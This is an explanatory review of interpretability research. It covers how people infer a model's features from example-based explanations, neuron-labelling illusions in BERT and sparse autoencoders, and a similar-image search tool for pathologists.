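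The researchers trained models to rely on one of three signals: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a model had learned its signal, they added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on the signal if it then assigned more than 85 per cent of those images to the class associated with the signal.

In the user study, 200 people assessed a classifier of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Some participants saw training images ranked by their influence on the model's result for a given image. Others saw saliency maps, scores for named concepts, or only the model's predictions. All participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, and explained why.

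None of the explanations helped people who did not know about the signal. Among those who did, only the concept scores helped, and only when the signal was visible, so ranked training examples helped neither group. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone using such examples to start from an image that contains the suspected signal, which is possible only for someone who already suspects one.

Asking people whether they would deploy a model is an indirect way to measure what they noticed about it. Sixt and colleagues tried this measure in pilot studies and dropped it because participants called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may likewise have noticed the signal and not minded it.

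Viewers may have failed even though the examples contained a clue. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the viewer with a second classifier. For each of three spurious signals, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier to tell the two groups apart from their explanations, then tested it on new models. On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier used influential training examples to identify the right group 88.7 per cent of the time when the signal was a small square, 88.1 per cent when it was a stripe and 79.5 per cent when it was noise, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Examples did better than saliency maps and concept scores on all three signals.

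The comparison is unfair to people, because the second classifier was trained on explanations from 140 models labeled with the correct answers, while a human viewer usually sees explanations from one model and gets no answers. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that the information is often imperceptible to people, but they did not test any people. Their classifier also only had to detect whether a model relied on a spurious signal, which it could do without identifying the signal.

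### Predicting what the model will do

Most real models have no list of the features they used, so researchers can't check people's answers against one. Researchers therefore often measure simulatability by asking people to predict the model's output, which they can always check.

Yang and colleagues use a method for choosing examples that treats explanation as teaching. Their 2021 experiment is the largest of this kind discussed here. They analysed data from 631 people, who each saw 150 photographs and guessed which of two labels a "robot" had given each one. The robot was ResNet-50, which had labelled 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly. For example, it had labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole", and people chose between "barn" and "flagpole".

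A control group of 76 people saw only the photograph and the two labels. Another group of 66 also saw two examples of each category, which the method had chosen as helpful, and saliency maps on all five pictures.

| | No explanation | Examples and saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

The explanations made people better at predicting the classifier's errors and somewhat worse at predicting its correct answers. The overall improvement depends on the unusually high proportion of errors. If a classifier were right 90 per cent of the time and people's success rates on errors and correct answers stayed the same, they would predict about 80 per cent of its outputs without the explanation and 75 per cent with it. At those rates, the explanation helps overall only when the classifier is wrong on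 more than about 36 per cent of images. These figures are only a rough guide, because people might behave differently with a classifier they knew to be accurate.

The improvement is also weak evidence about the effect of examples, because this group saw saliency maps too. Yang and colleagues ran 15 versions of the experiment, which let them separate the two effects. When they accounted for other differences between the versions, they found that adding examples had no significant effect on people's predictions, whether the classifier was right (p = 0.11) or wrong (p = 0.49). Saliency maps raised the odds of predicting an error by about half and lowered the odds of predicting a correct answer by more than 40 per cent. Most of the pattern in the table therefore seems to come from the maps.

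The analysis of examples combined helpful sets with random ones, which could hide a benefit from good examples. Helpful examples roughly doubled the odds of a correct prediction compared with random ones when the classifier was right, but made no significant difference when the classifier was wrong (p = 0.08).

Examples may help mostly by teaching people the categories, rather than how the classifier works. They were most useful when the categories were unfamiliar and the classifier was right. Someone who can't tell a Border terrier from a Norwich terrier may learn the difference from four photographs, identify the dog, and assume that the classifier identified it too. If the classifier is right, this person will predict its answer correctly without having learned how it works.

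### Belief projection

A person who recognised every object and assumed that the classifier did too would predict all its correct answers and none of its errors, scoring 33 per cent overall. The control group's results were closer to this than to guessing, which would give 50 per cent on both correct answers and errors.

Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to belief projection. In support of this interpretation, the more familiar the categories were, the better people predicted the classifier's correct answers and the worse they predicted its errors. They seem to have expected the classifier to find an image easy when they did, like the participants who were puzzled by Sixt and colleagues' "unsure" column.

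In 2022, Yang and colleagues turned belief projection into a mathematical model of how people interpret saliency maps. It assumes that viewers compare the map on the screen with the one they would have drawn themselves. If the map resembles what they would have marked for "quill" more than what they would have marked for "toaster", they move towards thinking that the classifier said "quill". In symbols:

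P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) × exp[−λ(1 − sim(e, e_c))]

Here x is the image, c a possible label, e the map on the screen and e_c the map the viewer would draw to justify c. P(c | x) is the viewer's prior for that label. The function sim measures how similar the two maps are, up to a maximum of 1. The number λ controls how quickly a mismatch counts against a label, and it is the only quantity the researchers fitted to people's answers.

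Suppose a viewer is 70 per cent sure that the classifier's label was "toaster" and 30 per cent sure that it was "quill". The map's similarity to what the viewer would have marked is 0.3 for a toaster and 0.8 for a quill. If λ is 4, the toaster gets 0.7 × e^(−2.8), or 0.043, and the quill gets 0.3 × e^(−0.8), or 0.135. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 raises the viewer's belief in "quill" from 30 to 76 per cent.

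The researchers measured each part of the formula with a different group of people, using the same 89 images. A group of 41 predicted the classifier's labels without an explanation, which gave the prior. They chose the true label 73 per cent of the time, although the classifier was right about only 30 of the images. Two more groups, totalling 137 people, marked the regions they considered important for each label. Finally, 46 people made predictions while looking at the saliency maps, and the researchers compared these answers with the formula's predictions.

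Across the 89 images, the rank correlation between how often people predicted the classifier correctly and the rate the formula predicted was 0.86. Yang and colleagues had not planned this test, and some of the agreement must come from the prior, which they had measured directly. Their planned comparison is a better check. The full formula predicted people's answers more accurately than a version that used the prior alone (p = 0.006), so comparing maps seems to explain part of how people change their minds. People's predictions became less accurate for 33 of the images, and the formula captured declines as well as improvements.

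The test covered only saliency maps. People may interpret similarity explanations in much the same way, by comparing the example shown with the one they would have picked. A person who recognises water birds by their webbing might well have picked the red-footed prototype, and would then take it as confirmation that the classifier uses webbing too. No experiment described here has tested this directly.

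### Predictions from sentences and scenes

In *PROTOTEX*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) tested examples connected to the classifier's own calculation, whereas Yang and colleagues' examples came from a selection method. The PROTOTEX model decides whether a sentence from a news article contains propaganda by measuring the sentence's distance from 20 prototypes. To explain a decision, the software shows the training sentence closest to each of the five prototypes that influenced it most.

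Participants saw a sentence with either five of the model's examples or five random ones, and predicted the model's decision. They were correct 50 per cent of the time with the model's examples and 43.3 per cent with random ones. Two of the five answer options meant "propaganda", two meant "not propaganda" and one meant "no idea", so choosing at random would be correct 40 per cent of the time.

Most of that difference comes from people's willingness to answer. Participants were unable to make a prediction in 23.3 per cent of cases with random examples, compared with 8 per cent with the model's examples. When they did make a prediction, it was right about 56 per cent of the time with random examples and 54 per cent with the model's. The model's examples therefore led to more correct predictions and more incorrect ones. They seem to have made people feel able to answer without making their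 answers more accurate.

Participants predicted the model's decision correctly 57 per cent of the time when the model was right and 43 per cent when it was wrong, which is what belief projection would produce. Das and colleagues used only 20 sentences and did not report a statistical test of the difference between the two sets of examples.

One illustration from Das and colleagues shows how easily sentences can share several features. The input describes a "feeding frenzy" around a politician, and one of its matches calls an investigation a "witch hunt". Das and colleagues marked the loaded phrases by hand for their readers, but participants did not see the marks. All the sentences are also about political scandals or investigations, so a participant could reasonably have concluded that the model matched them by subject. The illustration does not establish whether the model used the subject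 or the loaded language.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues showed people ten example images for each of four scene classes, such as bedrooms and cornfields, and asked which class the model would predict for a new image. People were right 60.0 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. With explanations that listed 8 to 32 named concepts instead, accuracy was 63 to 65 per cent, but the researchers calculated this from the concepts participants ticked, taking the class with the highest resulting score as the prediction.

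Examples were also the quickest explanation to use, at a median of 11.6 seconds per image, compared with 17.4 seconds for the shortest list of concepts. But participants who saw examples could do well by choosing the class whose pictures showed the same kind of place as the image, without having to judge which features of a bedroom the model had used.

### Why a correct prediction is not enough

A viewer can predict most of a model's outputs correctly while being wrong about which feature it uses. In the earlier pool of photographs, 200 birds have webbed feet, 100 have red feet and 50 have both. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 photographs in total, and the classifier outputs "match" whenever the feet are red, but the viewer believes it uses webbing. The viewer will correctly predict the output for the 50 birds with both features and the 750 with neither, which is 80 per cent of the pool.

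The other 200 photographs show birds with only one of the features. On these, the viewer who thinks the model used webbing is wrong every time, and a viewer who thinks it used red feet is right every time. People's predictions can therefore reveal which feature they inferred, but only if the researchers choose test images for which the candidate features lead to different predictions. Yang and colleagues, Das and colleagues, and Ramaswamy and colleagues did not choose their images this way, because they wanted to know how well people could predict, not which feature people had in mind.

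A wrong prediction is just as hard to interpret. A viewer may know that leg position and colour both matter and still predict the wrong label for an animal whose leg position suggests one label and whose colour suggests the other. To get it right, the viewer must know how much each feature matters, which can't be read directly from the examples.

More recent work supports the point that similar scores can come from different reasoning. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI system's output from tables of five attributes, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. Some students also saw scores for how important each attribute had been to the output. The researchers wrote a small computer model of each strategy they heard, then fitted these models to the answers of 335 people online.

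People used the same importance scores in several ways. Some decided whether each attribute counted for or against a label, then added up the scores. Others looked at the attributes with the highest scores and recalled earlier cases with similar values, in effect making their own similarity explanation. A few ignored the wine's values and looked for patterns in the scores. This is a mistake because these scores don't show which label an attribute supports. In 22 to 35 per cent of sessions, depending on the data, the best-fitting strategy was one that didn't use the explanation.

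These groups did not reliably differ in accuracy. On the income data, people who mistakenly relied on patterns in the scores did not differ significantly in accuracy from those who used the most successful strategy, but so few people relied on those patterns that the test could have missed a real difference. Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred people's strategies from 18 answers at a time instead of asking them, so some of the classifications are probably wrong. They studied importance scores, and nobody appears to have done the same for similarity explanations that show neighbours or prototypes.

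Asking about features directly, as Sixt and colleagues did, comes closer to measuring what people infer, but the questions can themselves suggest features. A person who reads "How relevant is the animal's colour?" is likely to go back and check the colour, even if it had never occurred to them. Without that prompt, fewer than 59 per cent might have recognised the colour's relevance with the grid. A fixed list also cannot record an inferred feature that isn't on it, such as the animal's size or its place in the frame.

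## Reading what a unit detects from its top examples

Researchers who study the inside of a network have no fixed list of features to choose from. They look for something that a unit's top-activating examples share and name the unit after it. If most of the examples mention songs, they call it a "song" unit. Vijayakumar (2023), in *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, describes several studies of language models that relied on experts to find patterns by inspection.

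Naming a unit puts the feature inferred from its top examples into words, so other people can test the inference. The name can be wrong even if it fits every example.

### Neuron 221 of BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for meaningful neurons in BERT, a 2018 language model. BERT turns a sentence into an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each position in the list as a neuron, so the activity of neuron 221 for a sentence is the number in that position.

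The researchers began with 164,246 questions from the website Quora. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel", so the neuron seemed to detect song titles or perhaps this form of question. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, however, the top sentences opened with a date. One was about a football club's plans for a stadium, and another was about a pilot who rammed a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, a character took something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. The researchers used the same BERT model in each test and changed only the collection of sentences, or corpus.

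To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, they used four corpora with 624,712 sentences in total: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia sentences, another sample from Wikipedia and the novels. They picked neurons at random and listed the ten sentences that activated each one most. For comparison, they made random directions by giving each of the 768 numbers a random weight:

score = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v₇₆₈x₇₆₈

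Here x is the sentence's embedding and v is the list of weights. For a neuron, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Some sets of ten sentences were also drawn at random.

Two annotators looked at each set and recorded any pattern, meaning a property that at least three of the sentences shared. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether these were top sentences or random ones.

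| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators disagreed | Average number fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

Annotators found patterns far more often in the top sentences than in random sentences, so the patterns were real. But the top sentences for random directions showed patterns as often as those for neurons did. Nobody had trained BERT to detect anything along a random direction, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is poor evidence that the neuron specialises in that pattern.

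The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. That average may come from only a handful of neurons, because the counts for the separate corpora add up to 25 sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues also didn't know what any of the neurons responded to, so they could show that labels from different corpora conflicted, but not which label, if any, was right. For most pairs of corpora, the neuron's activity levels on the top ten sentences did not overlap, so one corpus often activated the neuron more strongly than the other.

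### Why the pattern changed with the corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. A simple classifier could identify the corpus of most sentences from their embeddings. The top sentences in each corpus therefore come from different regions of the embedding space. Wikipedia, for example, contains few questions about songs.

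That explains why the patterns differ. The researchers attribute the existence of patterns mainly to local clustering, since BERT gives similar sentences similar embeddings. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to include several from the same cluster, which share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to it. To test this, they compared the distances among the top sentences with those sentences' distances to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (0.026 against 0.010, p = 0.0004). Both overlaps are very low on a scale from 0 to 1, so this is fairly weak support.

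The third cause is the annotators. One found 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another found 23 patterns in 40 sets. Annotators may have imagined some of the patterns.

Because of the clustering, a few odd sentences can also mislead people about many neurons at once. A single Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The 1 per cent of Quora sentences most distant from the others filled 48 per cent of the top-ten places. Still, the conflicting patterns remained when the researchers left out those sentences, and even when they left out the most distant 10 per cent.

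Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish a global concept, which becomes more common along a direction wherever one starts, from a dataset-level concept, which does so only within one corpus. On a map, cold is like a global concept, because travelling north through Europe generally brings colder weather whichever country one starts in. Fishing ports are like a dataset-level concept, because travelling east brings more of them in a country whose only coast is in the east, but not in the country next door. The ten most easterly towns might also happen to be mining towns, and a list of them would suggest that "east" means "mining", although travelling east from anywhere else doesn't lead to more mines.

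To look for both kinds of concept, the researchers sorted the sentences in each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activity and checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common words or symbols rose or fell steadily from group to group. A steady trend would occur by chance in 1.7 per cent of cases. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed one, but only 1.9 per cent did so in all four corpora. Chance would almost never produce a steady trend in all four, so global concepts exist, but they are much rarer than dataset-level ones. The items that most often followed a steady trend were quotation marks and words such as "can", "is" and "are", which someone reading ten sentences about songs would be unlikely to notice.

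### How well people predict a unit's response

Experiments with image networks have given more encouraging results. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one that activated the unit more. The ten people in the first experiment were right 92 per cent of the time, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. When the examples were instead images that software had generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible, they were right 82 per cent of the time.

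In a second experiment with 23 people, participants were right 73 per cent of the time after seeing a single strongly activating photograph, and 91 per cent after seeing nine from each extreme. Experts did no better than lay people. Most of the units were chosen at random, and hand-picked units gave similar results, so the accuracy was not due to researchers picking units that were easy to understand.

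In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task on a much larger scale, with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 online participants. Average accuracy with photographs was about 80 per cent for every network. Larger and more accurate networks were no easier to read, and participants scored slightly lower on two recent designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the test.

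These results show that people learn something useful about a unit from its top examples, but not that they infer the right feature. If a unit responds to red feet, a participant who has inferred webbing will still be right whenever the new photograph shows both. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the correct image, and could not explain how they had done so. They thought the difficult units included some whose images gave conflicting information about which shared features mattered most.

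Photographs that activate the unit less strongly are more likely to contain one of the two features without the other. Zimmermann and colleagues tested such photographs with two networks. They still used the most extreme examples as the explanation, but took the new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activity instead of the top, with matching changes at the low end. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile. With generated images as the explanation, it fell almost to the level of guessing. Units that people had read well in the easier test were not necessarily easy to read in the harder one.

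A drop like this is to be expected if people had inferred a confounded feature, but it could also have another cause. The two new photographs differ less in how strongly they activate the unit, so the choice would be harder even for someone who knew exactly what the unit detects. Zimmermann and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought the photographs shared, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

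### Sparse autoencoders and labels written by machines

A neuron in a language model may respond to several unrelated things. Since 2023, many researchers have therefore studied learned directions instead, which they find with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained on the numbers that the language model calculates in one of its layers. It rewrites each list of numbers, x, as a combination of a few directions from a long stock:

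x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The directions d and the constant b are the same for every input, while the strengths f vary with the input and are never negative. Training makes the combination as close to x as possible while keeping most strengths at zero. Each strength is the activity of one unit. Researchers call these units "features", although they are parts of a network and not properties of a text. They hope that a unit active for only a few inputs will stand for a single thing.

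A sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 units, too many for people to label, so a language model usually labels them. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), for example, GPT-5 receives the 15 responses that most activate a unit and describes what they have in common. A language model usually also scores the label by using it to predict which other texts will activate the unit.

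The scores can be high for poor labels. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 of the labels with the best scores and tested each in two ways. They collected sentences that fitted the label and checked whether these activated the neuron. They also collected sentences that activated the neuron and checked whether these fitted the label:

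precision = sentences that fit and activate ÷ sentences that fit

recall = sentences that fit and activate ÷ sentences that activate

Average precision was 0.64, meaning that more than a third of the sentences that fitted a label left the neuron inactive. Average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the sentences that activated the neuron did not fit its label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence with "Wednesday" but not to one with "Thursday". The original scores did not predict which of these 300 labels were better.

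Huang and colleagues explain why such labels can still score well. Imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4 scored each label on ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five drawn at random. The mistake would show only if one of the random texts contained "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance is:

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

The label would therefore escape detection 99.5 per cent of the time, although half of what it predicts is false.

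Labels for the units of sparse autoencoders can fail in the same way. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a unit labelled "third-person singular verbs" but which responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is such a verb, so the label fitted the examples, but new texts written to match the label did not activate the unit.

A good average score for the labels doesn't even show that the units are meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that kept important parts random. Labels scored 0.90 for the ordinary versions and 0.87 for the random ones. Similarly, random directions in BERT produced patterns as often as its neurons did.

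The units that seem most important may also be specific to one training run. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model several times from different random starting points. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 units whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 units chosen at random. Delisle and Tan traced this to one dominant direction in the model's activity. In the models where they corrected for it, 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top 50 units recurred. Without the correction, even an accurate label for one of these units may describe something another run would not produce.

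### Units that seemed to detect reasoning

Some researchers have looked for units that respond when a language model reasons through a problem. They compare texts that contain step-by-step reasoning with ordinary texts and pick the units whose activity differs most. But reasoning texts also use phrases like "wait" and "let me" more often, so a unit picked this way may respond to the wording rather than the reasoning.

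Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether units that appear to detect reasoning respond to particular words and short phrases. They used six models and 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning texts. In each configuration, they selected the 100 units that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary text. They then found the words and short phrases that most activated each unit, inserted a few of them into ordinary text, and measured the unit's activity again.

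Depending on the configuration, 45 to 90 per cent of the units became more active, though this range includes small effects. In the 14 configurations that Ma and colleagues report in most detail, the effect was large for an average of 44 per cent of units. They also tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest result for each unit, which makes an effect easier to find.

Inserted words did not explain the remaining units, so the researchers examined 248 of these with the help of another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. It received a unit's top examples and proposed what the unit might detect. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

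- A text with the proposed pattern but no reasoning. This counted against the unit if its activity exceeded half the maximum for the original reasoning texts.
- A paraphrase of a reasoning text that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. This counted against the unit if its activity fell below a twentieth of that maximum.

Gemini could revise its proposal and try again for up to ten rounds, after which it classified none of the 248 units as genuine detectors of reasoning. Many units responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to the formal phrasing of a textbook problem.

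The test is strict enough that ten rounds of searching might find counterexamples even for a fairly good detector. Since no unit passed, the results also don't show that a genuine detector would pass. Ma and colleagues point out that a model might spread reasoning over many units, and a search for a single "reasoning unit" would then miss it.

They also offer a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders might capture wording more readily than other features of reasoning. Suppose that reasoning texts always produce a cue, such as "wait", with a strength of 1 in one direction. Everything else about the reasoning varies from text to text. Its total squared size is also 1, but spread over 100 directions, so its typical strength in each is 0.1. The training penalty in effect subtracts a fixed amount from every strength and sets anything smaller to zero. If that amount is 0.3, the cue keeps a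 strength of 0.7, but a varying part survives only when it is more than three times its typical size, which happens about 0.3 per cent of the time. The sparse autoencoder therefore keeps the cue and loses almost all the rest. This idealised calculation leaves out much of real training, but it suggests that the units may be skewed towards simple cues before anyone labels them.

### One label for many units

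A label can be true of a unit but too general to distinguish it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 units that human experts had labelled in two language models. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of the units shared a label with at least one other. They had given 101 units the label "plural nouns".

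McCann measured the loss in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Picking out one unit from 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85. Someone who knows only the label is about as uncertain as if they were choosing among roughly seven units (2^2.85).

Units can correctly share a label, since a model may track plural nouns in several layers. The experts had also labelled many similar units, which increases the overlap. But their notes show that the short labels left out details. One "plural nouns" unit was active in algebra, another in scientific text, and another mainly in one grammatical position. A reader who sees only "plural nouns" would expect all of these units to respond to any plural noun.

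### Experts and machine-written labels

People still check some of the labels that language models write. To make this easier, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built an interface that three experts used on the 16,384 units of one sparse autoencoder. For each unit, the interface showed texts that activated it, labels from three language models and several automatic scores. In about two hours, each expert assigned a final category by hand to between 85 and 106 units. Software then extended their judgements to the rest.

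In the three sets of results, the labels described 45 to 51 per cent of the units well. Another 43 to 46 per cent were noisy, meaning that the texts activating them had no coherent pattern. A noisy unit has no correct label of the usual kind, but a language model that has to label it will still produce a label.

The researchers compared these judgements with a rule that used only the automatic scores. For 233 units, one of the researchers had worked out reference answers with the help of Claude Opus 4.8. The rule identified 10 per cent of the noisy units and passed 58 per cent of them as well explained. The experts identified 67 to 87 per cent of the noisy units, but they missed more of the units with good labels than the rule did. The reference answers are one person's interpretation, so these figures measure agreement with that person more than accuracy.

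A list of a unit's top examples cannot show exceptions to the pattern it suggests, because words that don't activate the unit are not on the list. One unit responded to "station", "static" and "Stanford", which suggests that it detects words beginning with "sta". An expert who compared it with a similar unit found that it did not seem to respond to "state", which activated the other unit instead.

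Seeing a machine's label first could also affect what an expert noticed. One expert read the label "missing" before looking at the texts, searched them for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label. On a closer look, the idea was there, in phrases such as "citation omitted". The same expert reversed two other decisions in a similar way. The other two experts, who formed their own views from the texts first, did not have this problem. This is a direct observation of people misreading examples, but it is anecdotal because there were only three experts.

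Evidence about people should not be treated as evidence about language models, or vice versa. The BERT annotators, the participants who chose between photographs and these three experts were people, but GPT-4 wrote the mistaken labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons, so those labels are not evidence of what a person would have written. None of these researchers gave people and language models the same lists for units already known to use a particular feature, so this work doesn't establish whether people or language models make fewer mistakes.

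People and language models have the same difficulty with confounded features. If every text on a list mentions a song and has the same grammatical form, nothing on the list favours one feature over the other. A more capable reader may think of more candidates, but will still have to choose according to what seems plausible. A person judges that from experience and a language model from its training, much of it on human writing, so the model's guesses may well resemble a person's.

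### Checks on a label

The simplest check is to repeat the search in another corpus, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. This would have immediately shown that the "song" label for neuron 221 was wrong. But the check works only if the features are less closely linked in the new corpus. A second website full of questions about lyrics would probably have led to the same mistake.

Researchers can also sample inputs that activate a unit less strongly. Ten sentences are about 0.006 per cent of the Quora corpus. In *DECODE*, Kim and colleagues divided the activating texts into four levels of activity and took five from each. *Glyph* (2026), which labels units in a model of patient records, draws 20 samples at random from the most active quarter. A wider sample may include texts that have the feature the model used without the features that usually occur with it, but weakly activating texts can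 be noisy and make a real pattern harder to see.

*Glyph* also gives the labelling model 20 samples that do not activate the unit, which help it ignore features common to all patients. But random negatives seldom separate features that usually occur together, as the "2001" example shows. Near-miss negatives, which resemble the activating texts but leave the unit inactive, are chosen to separate such features. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, used similar sentences as near-miss negatives because machine-written labels tended to be too broad.

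McCann proposes a test for units that share a label. A judge, usually a language model, sees one unit's label and two texts, one that activates only that unit and one that activates only a close neighbour. The judge picks the text it thinks activates the labelled unit. If it is right no more than half the time, the label does not distinguish the units. The label "plural nouns" would probably fail against many of the unit's neighbours, but McCann has not yet tested the method.

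When the corpus has no suitable text, someone can write one. The inserted words and paraphrases in the study of reasoning units are constructed counterexamples, and so are the texts that failed to activate the supposed verb unit. They work like a perturbation test and have the same weakness: someone has to think of the rival feature first. One of the experts in the *DECODE* study asked for a way to type in a sentence and see whether the unit responded, which a fixed list of examples can't show.

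## Observations of people using systems that show similar examples

People who label a network's units want to know what the network detects. Most people who see similar examples are busy with another task, such as diagnosing a patient, and may wonder about the network's reasons only when a result surprises them. Several research groups have observed people in this position.

### An image search for tissue samples

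Pathologists examine samples of tissue and body fluid, often to diagnose cancer. When they are unsure, they may look for similar images in textbooks or online. Researchers at Google built SMILY ("Similar Medical Images Like Yours") to help with this search. A pathologist chooses an image, and the tool returns the most similar images from earlier cases with their diagnoses.

*Similar Image Search for Histopathology* (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019) describes a search tool in which a network turns each patch of tissue into an embedding of 128 numbers, and the software looks for the nearest neighbours. The researchers had trained the network on about 500 million photographs of everyday subjects such as dogs, trees and manufactured objects, and on no tissue, so there is little reason to expect it to group tissue by the features a pathologist would use.

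Two tissue images can be alike because they show the same organ, the same cancer, similar staining or the same structure, such as an artery. Hegde and colleagues tested some of these kinds of similarity separately, using samples from the breast, colon and prostate. At least one of the top five results showed the same structure as the query in 65.3 per cent of searches, and the same structure in the same organ in 40.0 per cent. In about a quarter of searches, then, the only top-five results with the right structure came from the wrong organ.

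Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, showed search results to three pathologists over several months. The pathologists wanted to control which kind of similarity counted, which fits Goodman's point that "similar" means little until someone says in what respect. One wanted to be sure that the search was "triggering on" a particular gland. Pathologists might also care about inflammation at one moment and want the search to ignore it the next. Some of the features they cared about were in a specific part of the image, while others, such as patterns they called "sheets", "rosette" and "silky", ran all through it.

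### Three ways to refine a search

Cai and colleagues gave SMILY three tools for this:

- **Region.** The user crops part of the image, such as one gland, and the software searches again using only the crop.
- **Example.** The user picks search results that show the right feature. The software averages their embeddings and searches from that average, ignoring the original image.
- **Concept.** The user moves a slider to ask for more or less of a named feature, such as fused glands, which help to distinguish grade 3 from grade 4 prostate cancer.

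To build the sliders, two pathologists marked which of 100 images contained each concept. For each one, software found the boundary that best separated the embeddings of images with the concept from those of images without it. The direction at right angles to this boundary, V, leads towards more of the concept. Setting the slider to +0.5 changes the query's embedding, q, to:

q′ = q + 0.5V

Suppose that embeddings have two numbers, with the query q at (0.2, 0.6) and V equal to (0.8, 0). Image A is at (0.25, 0.6) and image B is at (0.6, 0.5). The squared distance from the query is 0.0025 for A and 0.17 for B, so A comes first. The slider moves the query to (0.6, 0.6), where the squared distance is 0.1225 for A and 0.01 for B, so B comes first.

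The slider moves the query without changing the network or the distance measure. Pathologists can use it to ask for fused glands, but it doesn't show whether fused glands contributed to the original matches. V can also combine several features. If most of the marked images with fused glands were also darkly stained, the slider would probably bring up darker images too.

Early users expected "less fused" to mean separate glands, and were confused when the search sometimes returned images with no glands at all. The software had learned the concept by comparing images of fused glands with a random selection of other images. Cai and colleagues corrected this by using images of the opposite concept for the comparison.

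### Two evaluations

To check that the tools worked, Cai and colleagues had two pathologists rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly a desired feature appeared in the results. The pathologists did not know which results came from a refined search.

| Tool | Query images | Rating without tool | Rating with tool | Cases with more of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 10 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% |
| Example | 40 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% |
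| Concept | 40 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% |

Another pathologist looked at the images each slider produced, without seeing the concept names, and said what the slider seemed to capture. For most sliders, the pathologist named the intended concept and nothing else. For the fused glands slider, they also named three other concepts, two of which tend to occur with fused glands in the body. These extra guesses may have been accurate, because the slider's direction could have included those concepts. At its highest setting, the slider sometimes returned harmless tissue with small dots that look like heavily fused glands.

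This is close to a direct test of which feature people infer, but the only participant was one pathologist. The pathologist was less surprised by the extra concepts that had a biological link to fused glands. People may therefore accept a confounded feature without question more easily when it makes medical sense.

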